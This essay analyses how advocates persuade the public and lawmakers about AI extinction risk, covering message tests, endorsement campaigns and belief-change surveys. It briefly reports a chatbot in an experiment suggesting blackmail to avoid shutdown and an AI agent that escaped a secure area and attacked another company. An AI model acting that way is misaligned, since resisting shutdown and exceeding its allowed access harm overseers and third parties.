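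Paid videos can still reach many people. All the videos on ControlAI's own channel received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026, while one paid collaboration received 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of the science show *SciShow* received 1.8 million. If every view of those two videos came from a different person, and one in a thousand viewers began to take the risk seriously, that would be about 3,400 people, more than Open Philanthropy's estimate of the number of engaged effective altruists in 2020. But the one-in-a-thousand rate is invented, and someone who finds a video convincing has done much less than someone who has changed career.

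Seeking popularity also makes the message somewhat less accurate, as Vaughan's argument about fidelity would predict. The creator Drew Spartz made a video about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in the research paper. It then reached 10 million views. Presenters also don't always believe the message. Hank Green, who made the paid *SciShow* episode, said he leaned towards thinking the idea that AI would kill everyone was silly.

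### Starting from jobs and children

Trippenbach and colleagues think it is a mistake to begin with a warning of extinction, which came last in their own message test. Reminders of death make people defensive, so they dismiss the message and hold on to their existing beliefs. People also underestimate exponential growth, which makes rapidly self-improving AI seem unrealistic. And they find it hard to engage with anything they can't relate to their own lives, such as a machine takeover, which nobody has lived through.

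Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people already worried about AI will find this strange, because early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. They suggest that such people are unusual in being able to think about death and remain effective. If that is right, the people who write these warnings are poor judges of how most readers will respond.

*The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, doesn't fit this theory well. The paper lists it among films that mobilised the public, though few subjects are deadlier. One explanation is that people in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and millions remembered the bombing of their own cities. So an unprecedented catastrophe can move ordinary people if they can picture it, and campaigners may have to help them picture one caused by AI.

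Trippenbach and colleagues would start with jobs and children's relationships with chatbots. They expect concern about these to make AI an important political issue, and so to create "policy demand" for measures that also reduce the larger risks. McCoy similarly argues that people worried about extinction can't match the industry's money unless they form a coalition with larger groups. Transformer's essay describes an imaginary family in Ohio who already have reasons to listen. The father is uneasy about AI at work, a company is building a data centre behind the local school, and the daughter is thinking of leaving college for a construction job.

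This version of persuading the public also selects its audience. The Seismic Foundation asked about 10,000 people in five countries to place themselves between pairs of opposed statements, then sorted them by their answers into twenty groups. The paper recommends two of these groups, which it calls Tech-Positive Urbanites and World Guardians, partly because their members vote and take civic action more than most people. These members don't necessarily enjoy strange ideas, but they aren't quite typical either.

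The case is weakest where it assumes that concern about near harms will lead to concern about extinction. In the message test, people were asked which arguments would make them most likely to act. The test did not track whether, for example, a parent who signed a petition about chatbots later supported limits on superintelligence. One organiser who had worked at PauseAI originally expected this kind of shift, just as people who become vegan for environmental reasons often come to accept the moral ones. PauseAI persuaded the organisers of a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to AI to share its material, but got no response. The former PauseAI organiser concluded that extinction should stay at the centre of every campaign, including those about more immediate issues.

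Success could also cause problems. *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* warns that rules adopted for other reasons can make it harder to pass the ones that would prevent extinction, for example because legislators may feel they have already dealt with AI. But a coalition's bill can address extinction too. A reader of *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* (2026) pointed out that Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to halt the building of data centres would also ban exports of advanced chips to countries without laws protecting workers, the environment and humanity from the dangers of AI, including existential ones.

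### Leicht's objection

Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, thinks neither message should become the basis of an organised movement. In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), he argued that people who set out to create one would probably do more harm than good.

He starts with how movements hold together. Members commit to a few definite demands and tend to see any change in them as betrayal, but the right demands about AI keep changing. A movement formed to pause AI at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would have been asking for something unworkable by 2025. The campaign for Britain to leave the European Union succeeded by uniting people with very different grievances behind one fixed goal, and could not easily have led them to another. Road-safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can see whether deaths are falling, but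 nobody can see whether the risk of extinction is falling.

A movement might also abandon its original purpose. The argument that AI could escape human control is complicated, so organisers would have to recruit people who care more about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies. Those causes are easier to understand and campaign on, and would gradually take over. Politicians could then satisfy the movement with laws that regulate AI but do little about the most dangerous systems.

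Leicht's next concern is astroturfing, which means passing off an organised campaign as a spontaneous one. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. He thinks they did so because they believed the popular opposition, voiced by figures such as Steve Bannon, was genuine. Politicians care little about the votes of 5,000 campaigners, but treat the campaigners as a sign of much wider public opinion. If opponents could show that AI safety funders had organised the campaign, that sign would be worthless, and politicians might dismiss genuine supporters too.

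Finally, Leicht fears for the experts' reputation. Research on other causes suggests that radical protesters can help moderates by making them look reasonable, but only if the public can tell the two apart. That would be difficult if the groups shared funders and a name. He would prefer a variety of narrow organisations, each speaking for a real constituency on its own issue. His model is Encode, a youth advocacy group that has made progress by backing legislation against child sexual abuse material.

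### The replies

The angriest reply came from Sherman, in the comments under the essay. He asked how Leicht dared to say that Sherman and everyone else had no right to understand the risk and form an opinion about it. He wrote that a small group in San Francisco should not decide who hears about the greatest danger to their families. He added that people believe their neighbours far more than experts, so protecting the experts' reputation would achieve little. Leicht answered that anyone who wanted to take part should do so, and that he opposed only building a movement strategically. He argued that nobody would need to build one if the public cared as much as Sherman thought.

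That answers the charge of wanting to keep people out, but it is hard to tell a genuine movement from a manufactured one. Sherman knew nothing about AI until he read Yudkowsky's article in *Time*, so he himself was reached through outreach. Encode has organisers too. Leicht's distinction works best for groups that represent worries people already had, and much less well for a danger most people have never considered.

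Others doubt that there is a choice. *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?* argues that a populist movement is coming anyway, and McCoy expects Congress to legislate under pressure from whichever groups get involved. If they are right, staying away would not prevent the chaos that Leicht fears, though it would spare AI safety funders the accusation of having caused it. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* recommends guiding this popular energy without lecturing people. For example, someone who corrects a neighbour's facts about data centres should also show that they take seriously the neighbour's complaint about how the companies treat local communities.

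To avoid being taken over, PauseAI's American branch requires members to support its proposed solutions. Felix de Simone, its organising director, told Transformer that people with any worry about AI are welcome on that condition. A pause may be a simple enough demand to hold together people with different worries, as leaving the EU was. But another commenter under Leicht's essay thought that populist movements thrive on changing demands, since much the same Brexit coalition later regrouped around the complaint that elites had thwarted it. The commenter acknowledged that this hardly made for good policy.

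The evidence on radicals is mixed. Insulate Britain blocked major roads and was very unpopular, but protest researchers at Social Change Lab credit it with greatly raising the profile of home insulation and helping more moderate groups. Events since Leicht's essay show how guilt by association can work. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old who, according to Transformer, had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's online chat group. PauseAI condemned the attack, but OpenAI's head of global affairs blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". Sherman had already lost his job leading public engagement at the Center for AI Safety, a little over two weeks after he was hired, over recordings in which he called burning down AI laboratories the "proper reaction" to the race. He said he regretted the wording. Transformer's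 essay still argues that political organising makes violence less likely by giving angry people something else to do, and notes that decades of climate activism have not led to the attacks on oil executives one might have expected.

Even a successful public campaign may also take too long. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI in Britain, is encouraged by the campaign against the slave trade, which quickly changed the public's mind about a practice deeply embedded in the economy. But the trade was banned only twenty years after the campaign's committee was founded in 1787, and slavery itself lasted about three decades more. Soares can't expect to have that long, since he thinks there may be too little time even to lead people from familiar worries to concern about extinction.

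Supporters and opponents of a movement both fear that AI will become a cause of the left or the right. De Simone wants to avoid what happened to climate change in the United States "at all costs". A reader of Transformer's essay thought that its coalition of left-wing causes would invite the same partisan split and have little influence over a right-wing administration. The reader wanted campaigners to speak to conservatives in their own terms, about machines that would leave people living on government payments with no way to better themselves through hard work.

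## The case for winning respected endorsers first

A warning sounds less partisan and much less strange once a retired admiral and a Nobel laureate have signed it. Some advocates therefore begin by seeking *endorsement*, which is public support for a claim by a named person or group whose standing others recognise. If typical reasoners accept whatever the mainstream takes seriously, an advocate can recruit the people who shape mainstream opinion, and typical reasoners can then accept the warning without having to dissent. These advocates don't try to make typical reasoners more independent.

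### From private agreement to common knowledge

The approach needs respected people who already agree in private, or who would after a conversation. Their silence can mislead everyone, including each other, about how common their view is. In a lecture that nobody can follow, each student notices that no one is asking questions, concludes that the others have understood, and keeps quiet too. Psychologists call this *pluralistic ignorance*: many people privately hold a view, and each wrongly thinks that few others do. A professor who worries about AI but has never heard a colleague mention such worries may make the same mistake.

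An organiser who suspects this can proceed in four steps:

1. Approach likely sympathisers one at a time and find out who agrees.
2. Offer them a cheap way to say so, such as a single sentence that commits them to no particular theory or remedy.
3. Publish all the names at once, so that nobody has to go first.
4. Get the list into the press, so that people hear about it and know that others have heard too.

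Publishing the names together matters because someone who would sign alongside twenty colleagues may refuse to sign alone. When all the names appear at once, every signer has enough company. Press coverage then creates *common knowledge*, which exists when everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. A hundred officials who each receive a confidential memo about AI can't tell how their colleagues would react if they raised it, but they can if they have all seen the same front page.

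In principle, a list of respected signatories can weaken both pressures to conform. Some people assume that experts would be worried if there were anything to worry about, and the list shows them that some experts are. People who were afraid of looking like cranks can point to the list. Experiments can test how much this news changes beliefs, but the campaigns show what prominent people will sign.

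### One sentence in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking for a six-month halt to AI training. Silicon Valley did not heed it, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025). On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a much less demanding statement, a single sentence saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It gave no probability and did not call for a halt to any work.

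The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that people can find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to create common knowledge of how many experts shared that concern. More than 300 people had signed at the launch, according to CIO Dive. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Altman of OpenAI, Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) says that staff verified signatures by email or personal contact, and that Meta's leaders had not signed. It also describes the coalition as "establishing" extinction risk as one of the world's most important problems, but a list of names cannot establish that.

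The statement received wide coverage, from the New York Times to Fox News. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* also reported a change of tone at the White House, whose press secretary had earlier laughed at the idea of extinction from AI. The administration's new research plan called for work on existential risk from artificial general intelligence, but the statement can't have caused this, because the plan was released on 23 May, a week before the statement.

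The clearest effect of these endorsements was that later advocates could cite them. Soares recommends asking dismissive people what they think they know that the Nobel laureates, the heads of the laboratories and the most cited researchers don't. Nobody at the Singularity Institute could have asked that in 2010, before such people had endorsed the concern.

### A stronger demand in 2025

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 scientists, political figures and celebrities at the launch. The Future of Life Institute reported over 15,000 names by that evening, and the total later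 passed 50,000, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

The organisers had looked for variety as well as eminence. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), names Steve Bannon, President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, evangelical leaders, the Pope's adviser on AI and Prince Harry. A conservative who would distrust anything Rice signed may take notice of Bannon. The variety is a sensible precaution against the partisan split campaigners fear, because it makes the cause harder to assign to either side.

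The institute published a poll the same day. In it, 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it was safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current, unregulated pace. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans didn't want a race to superintelligence. That doesn't follow, because people who are undecided about the current pace haven't rejected it.

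Asking for more also changed who would sign. Hinton and Bengio signed both statements, but Hardin names none of the three company heads who signed in 2023 as signing the later one. They could agree that preventing extinction was a priority and keep building more powerful systems, but a prohibition would have applied to their own work.

### Lawmakers in Britain

ControlAI used the 2023 signatories to recruit further endorsers. In late 2024 its staff began offering briefings to British parliamentarians, most of whom they had never met. Leticia García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) that an adviser who simply announced that AI could cause extinction would have to prove it, and had no particular authority. So she opened by quoting the 2023 statement and handing over the list of names. Lawmakers would read down the page, and one or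 two remarked, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." She then explained how the technology worked and why people were worried.

The briefings ended with a request to sign a short statement. It begins by saying that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called the extinction risk a global priority. Signatories then say that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, praise specialised AI for science and medicine, and ask the government to deliver the binding regulation it had promised. García Martínez's *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat* (2026) reports that staffers and MPs who saw an early version all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". ControlAI kept the word, and by mid-May 2025 one in three of the lawmakers she had briefed had signed.

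Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI* reported that the campaign had more than 100 supporters by December, including former ministers for defence and AI. According to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, it had 125 by 5 May 2026, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Its two writers are members of Torchbearer Community, a group with close ties to ControlAI. They say that before the campaign only one sitting legislator anywhere, the US congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on AI extinction risk.

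They compared the campaign with eight others in Britain. Three of the comparisons are the most useful:

| Campaign | Request | Lawmakers | Time | Lawmakers per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Sign a statement calling for binding AI regulation | 125 | 16 months | 94 |
| Zero Hour | Back a climate and nature bill | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 |
| People's Pledge | Back a referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 months | 87 |
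| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | Sign a parliamentary motion for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 |

ControlAI did this with about three people working on the British Parliament and no inside contacts, and its subject was far less familiar than those of the other campaigns. But the People's Pledge counted only MPs, while about half of ControlAI's Westminster supporters are peers. ControlAI had therefore recruited roughly 46 MPs in sixteen months, about 7% of the House of Commons. The Big Ask also ended in the Climate Change Act of 2008, whereas ControlAI has yet to change the law.

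ControlAI hoped that support would start to spread by itself once enough lawmakers knew about the issue. There is some sign that it did, since the share of briefed lawmakers who signed rose from a third in the first months to about half over the whole period to May 2026, but the advisers' growing skill and the progress of AI could also explain the rise. The total then appears to have levelled off. It was still "more than 125" at the end of July, when *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the historian Yuval Noah Harari had endorsed the campaign. ControlAI had by then begun arguing for a prohibition, so it may have been putting its effort elsewhere.

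As well as signing, supporters raised the issue in Parliament. In a House of Lords debate on 8 January 2026, Lord Fairfax called the arrival of superintelligence the most pressing issue facing humanity (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In his question to the government, he cited a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, about autonomous AI systems that might evade human control. Parallel Parliament also records that three weeks later Lord Hunt asked about an international moratorium and thanked ControlAI for its help. In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel and others proposed giving ministers power to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency.

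On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence. ControlAI had drafted it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to back the bill. The government refused (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Bills like Sobel's very rarely become law without government support.

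Other official statements have come closer to the campaigners' position. A Commons committee has called for an AI Safety and Security Bill and a regulator able to halt dangerous training, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Burnham has told another committee that humans must always keep control of AI systems, and promised to put AI safety at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency. The September letter asked him to use that presidency to seek an agreement banning superintelligence.

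Other explanations are at least as good as ControlAI's influence. García Martínez herself acknowledges that outside events contributed to the change in Parliament. In July an AI agent that OpenAI was testing had escaped from a secure area and attacked another company. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham cited his conversations with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI laboratories. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office at some point, but its supporters were mostly backbenchers. lgonza found that ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

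### Who says yes

In 2025 Soares and Yudkowsky sought endorsements for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title makes vague agreement difficult. In his essay on courage for MIRI, Soares reported that they approached about seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement, and one said they had no time, which Soares thought might have been a polite refusal. They also approached prominent people to whom they had some remote connection, such as the economist Ben Bernanke, the geneticist George Church and the actor Stephen Fry, and most gave a solid endorsement.

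Unsolicited emails to very famous people, such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey, got few replies. Most people working in AI declined to comment, as did most elected officials. Some officials praised the book privately, but none of the members of Congress among them would endorse it publicly.

Soares took this as solid evidence that people are ready to hear blunt warnings, but his is an advocate's account, written while he was asking readers to preorder the book. He gives a definite total only for the national security group, and it is tiny. He couldn't recall any failed approach through a distant connection, but he thought there were probably a few, because the table of attempts "quickly devolved into chaos". The reaction of a friend who had helped draft SB 1047 is harder to dismiss. The friend thought the bill should have been milder, but said the endorsements were slightly breaking their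 model of what was politically acceptable.

The members of Congress who refused to endorse the book sympathised privately but had no low-risk way to say so, since praising it meant attaching their names to its title. Those who did sign often had less to lose. Mullen is retired, Bernanke no longer runs the Federal Reserve, and many who signed the British letter were former ministers. People who have left high office are good to ask first because they keep much of their standing but no longer need anyone's vote or approval, although they also have less power to act on what they have signed.

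### Warnings from inside the companies

By September 2026, some of the most widely read warnings were coming from people who built AI systems. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, drew over 110 million views on X. Coxon accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads an AI safety team at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger put the chance of this within ten years at over 10% and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

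Specialists already knew all this. Hinton had given odds of 10 to 20%, and Amodei had spoken of a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". But more people now knew that insiders thought so. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the warnings and a run of safety incidents caught the attention of British lawmakers, and the Labour MP Darren Jones wrote an open letter urging the United Nations to intervene.

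Amodei also argued that companies should deliberately slow the rate at which AI advances, and Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. The Jakarta Post opinion article *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) concluded that nobody could now easily dismiss calls for restraint as coming from outside the industry.

But insiders have interests of their own. Many people took Hubinger's post for a blunder or for "fear marketing" by a company weeks from going public. A warning that a product could destroy the world also advertises how powerful it is. Regulation may also benefit established companies if newcomers can't afford to comply, as Vice President J. D. Vance has argued. British lawmakers sometimes raised the suspicion of hype with García Martínez, who replied that Hinton had left Google to speak freely, that Bengio had no company to promote, and that some employees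 had been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak out.

The reply is stronger for some endorsers than for others. A pharmacist who tells a customer not to bother with an expensive remedy is more believable than one who recommends it, because the advice costs the shop a sale. Similarly, employees who support restrictions on their own employers are more credible than executives who support restraint in general. When Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for some violations, a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind endorsed it by name, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Their support is hard to see as marketing, but endorsements from a few employees don't show what most of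 their colleagues think.

### What the signers have agreed to

Even a sincere signature may mean very little. Someone could sign the 2023 statement while thinking that the chance of extinction was one in a thousand and that the answer was more research. Similarly, a lawmaker who signs ControlAI's statement agrees that eminent people *have said* that the risk of extinction should be a priority, which is true, but personally asserts only a danger to national and global security. This may partly explain why the staffers' prediction was wrong.

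Even when a statement is plainly worded, readers can overestimate what its signatories support. The 2025 statement calls for a prohibition, but the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of its most distinguished signatories, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. A legislator who counted Russell as a supporter of an outright ban would be overstating his position.

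Advocates can answer that a vague first commitment makes a definite second one easier, and the British campaign offers some support. Stan names five signatories of the September letter backing a ban. Four of them, John McDonnell, Zac Goldsmith, Arlene Foster and Robin Butler, also appear among the supporters of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which asks only for regulation. Five names are too few to show how many supporters went further, and some may have favoured a ban all along. But evidently some people who signed the milder statement weren't satisfied with it, though critics of small requests might have feared they would be.

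Endorsers also bring their own aims. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads the parliamentary campaign, told Ahmed that success would mean official recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, guardrails, and serious investment in British AI. The investment is compatible with the other aims if the money goes to specialised systems, but if it goes to a British competitor to OpenAI, the campaign will have helped add another company to the race.

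The remaining danger is that advocates weaken the claim themselves to win respected endorsers. García Martínez advises deciding in advance which parts of a proposal are essential and compromising only on the rest. ControlAI treated the word "extinction" as essential and lost less support than everyone had predicted. It is less clear whether this would have worked earlier. Soares's friend still wasn't sure that a bolder SB 1047 would have fared better, because the endorsements people were willing to give in 2025 don't show what they would have given in 2023.

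## Whether arguments move people's estimates of the risk

A signature doesn't show how likely the signer thinks the disaster is, or whether anybody's argument changed their mind. Several researchers have tested whether arguments change people's estimates by asking for an estimate, presenting an argument and asking again. The first answer is the audience's *baseline* and the change is the *shift*. We need both to tell whether a speaker changed the audience's views or chose an audience that already held them.

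Studies of this kind measure several things. *Belief* is the probability a person gives the risk, *worry* is how concerned they say they are, *priority* is how important they think society should consider the problem, and *action* is what they do about it. A smoker may believe that cigarettes will probably kill them and think the government should discourage smoking, yet rarely worry about it and never try to stop. Most of the evidence about AI is about belief and worry, although campaigners and recruiters ultimately need people to act.

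### A short argument on a screen

The simplest test came from AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop. Nathan Young and a colleague had collected arguments that AI is dangerous, and wondered whether the ones they found weak would also fail to convince the public. They ran four polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main poll, and described them in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*.

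Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI, if developed, was to cause human extinction or leave humanity "substantially disempowered". They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their estimate again. The average first estimate was 24%, but the median was 11% because a minority of very high answers pulled the average up.

In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points, and even that may be partly due to chance. If each of the roughly 175 people who changed their answer had tossed a coin to decide whether to raise or lower it, a split at least as uneven as 100 to 75 would happen about 7% of the time.

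Counterarguments seem to have had a larger effect. In the first poll, Young and the colleague had listed some under each argument. Of the 40 people who saw them, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. Coin tosses would produce a split as uneven as 21 to 7 only about 1% of the time. People weren't randomly assigned to see counterarguments, so some other difference between the polls may have contributed. But the result is discouraging for campaigners, since someone usually answers a warning in a newspaper. One reader suggested following each counterargument with a reply, to try to cancel the effect of merely learning that counterarguments exist.

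One of the eleven arguments was a control. Young and the colleague introduced it as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute a lot to producing music. Readers found it the third most compelling of the eleven. It came third from bottom at raising their estimates of the risk, but two of the genuine arguments did worse, including the one from expert opinion. The arguments that raised estimates most were about familiar human processes getting out of control, such as people acquiring catastrophic tools or events moving too fast. Only about 45 people read each argument, so a second poll could easily produce a different order.

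The estimates are also unreliable. People gave substantially lower ones when they chose from buttons, perhaps because a button marked "<1%" made a tiny probability seem respectable. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for how compelling it was, but cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. A commenter doubted that the typical person really believed there was a one-in-nine chance of extinction, since the world would look quite different if they did. AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy" and warns that nobody analysed it carefully or checked it for errors.

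### News items and an evening lecture

Longer material seems to move estimates more. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to make the public aware of such risks, showed news articles and videos about AI to 500 American and Dutch adults in ten surveys of 50 people each. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had a larger effect than articles.

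The Observatory also asked people, before and after, to list the events most likely to cause human extinction. On average, 40% added AI to the list or moved it up, with a range of 26% to 64% for individual items. This is weaker evidence than the change in probability, because people who have just watched a video about AI and extinction will naturally think of AI when asked about extinction. The scoring also counted a fall as no change, so random changes of mind could only make the items look more effective. The Observatory had no comparison group that watched something unrelated, and it didn't contact people later to see whether the effect lasted.

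On 11 March 2026 Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote. He talked for about 13 minutes, discussed the argument for 35 with the moderator, Harvard physicist Greg Kestin, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what happened to the audience's views. Kestin and Soares were measuring the success of their own event, though they published the exact questions and a long list of the study's limitations.

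About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction, or of something similarly permanent and severe, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 didn't change them. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median can jump a whole range when a few people whose estimates are near the middle change their answers.

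On average, people who had heard less about the arguments beforehand raised their estimates more. Among the 15 who had heard a little, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, for an average rise of 12 points. The average rise was 10 points for the 31 who had heard a moderate amount and 3 points for the 32 who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate Kestin's points against the argument, such as the possibility that language models understand human values better because they learn from human writing, but two people are too few to support any explanation.

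Unlike the AI Impacts poll, this event raised estimates of the risk even though the audience heard counterarguments. Having Soares there to answer them may have helped, but his audience had also chosen to come and hear him.

Newcomers' confidence in their answers rose by 0.8 on a five-point scale, more than other attendees' did. Kestin and Soares took the general rise in confidence as further evidence that people had really updated their beliefs. But a skilful speaker might also raise the confidence of people who had never heard the opposing case at length. Although the survey was anonymous, some attendees may have felt pressure to give the answer that seemed expected. Another 40 people completed only the first survey, and if people who were unimpressed were more likely to leave early or ignore the second one, the reported shift is too large.

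Survey respondents also said whether they agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, wording taken from the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. Agreement rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%. Before the talk, 43% of the same people had put the probability below 40%, so agreement with the statement is weak evidence of the probability people assign, both for an audience and for the statement's signatories.

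### How much of the audience's view came with it

| Study | Audience | Message | Average baseline | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 500 Americans | One short argument | 24% | +1.3 points |
| Existential Risk Observatory | 500 American and Dutch adults | One article or video | 13.5% | +6.8 points |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 people at a book talk | An hour of talk and discussion | 50.5% | +6.4 points |

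The Harvard audience's estimate of the risk started about 26 points above that of the Americans in the AI Impacts poll, and the talk raised it by about 6 points. The same rise would have brought the poll average to around 30%, still 20 points below where the Harvard audience began. A 12-point rise, like the one among newcomers, would have brought the poll average only to 36%.

The obvious explanation is self-selection. People who attend a lecture on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* probably find the title at least somewhat plausible. Answers to the question about priority, which was worded the same way each time, also suggest self-selection. According to Kestin and Soares, 70% of American voters agreed with the statement in a 2023 poll, but only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. At the talk, 93% agreed before Soares spoke.

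The figures of 26 points for selection and 6 for persuasion are not exact, because the two surveys differed in other ways. Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised their estimates. AI Impacts asked people to suppose that humanity did develop very advanced AI, and counted "substantial" disempowerment as well as the permanent and severe kind, which should have raised theirs. The Harvard survey labelled its middle range "roughly a coin flip", an easy choice for anyone with no idea of the risk. The polls also took place at different times, while AI was improving quickly. And people on a Harvard bookshop's mailing list differ from other Americans in education and much else, regardless of their views on AI.

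Self-selection had a larger effect than the talk unless these other differences together account for about 20 or more of the 26 points. Neither the Observatory's participants nor those of AI Impacts had come to hear about AI, yet the Observatory's baseline was about 10 points lower, presumably because the question, the date and the people recruited differed. Such differences can therefore easily produce 10 points, and 20 would not be astonishing. Self-selection probably had more influence than the talk on what the Harvard audience believed afterwards, but we can't tell from these figures how much more.

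Some attendees may have believed in the risk because they had already read the book, so self-selection can include the results of earlier persuasion. The survey provides a little evidence against this as the main explanation. If the arguments had produced the high baseline, people who had heard a great deal about them should have started with higher estimates than people who had heard little, but the estimates of the two groups didn't differ significantly. With a sample of 89, however, the survey could easily have missed a real difference.

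The most persuadable people in the room were those who had chosen to come but didn't yet know the argument. This favours combining selection with persuasion, by attracting interested strangers and then making the case to them properly. It is much less encouraging for someone addressing people who never asked to hear about AI, although the Observatory's results show that they can be persuaded too.

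None of these studies measured how many people came to take the risk seriously, and an organisation would need that figure to choose between seminars and advertising. A rise in someone's estimate from 5% to 8% doesn't mean they now take the risk seriously.

### Worry, tone and a real incident

Experiments with a comparison group can show more reliably whether a message changed people's views. Political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three such experiments, with 10,800 participants in Britain and the United States (Neuroscience News, *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*). Some participants saw headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic risk, and others saw headlines about present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The catastrophic headlines increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present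 harms, which remained much higher than concern about catastrophe throughout.

These experiments measured worry, so they don't show whether people's estimates of the probability changed. Their main purpose was to test the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. That complaint looks mistaken, at least for people reading headlines in a survey. But campaigners still can't tell from this whether to start with extinction, because a message that doesn't distract from other causes may still win little support.

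Tone affects what people conclude from a message. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, researchers compared fearful, hopeful and mixed messages about the risk with a control group. Fear raised people's perception of the risk the most. Hope raised it less but produced the most support for regulation, partly because it made people think regulation would work. Fear had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development. A campaigner who judged messages only by how much risk people perceived would choose fear and could lose some support for regulation.

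The research firm Engagious found by chance that describing a real attack by an AI agent made catastrophe more believable. In July and August 2026 it held two rounds of dial tests, in which people in focus groups turn a dial to register their reactions as they listen. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives didn't. For the second round, the firm replaced the warnings with an account of how OpenAI's escaped agent had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants hadn't heard about the attack, and many were horrified. The danger now seemed real, whereas it had sounded like conjecture in the first round.

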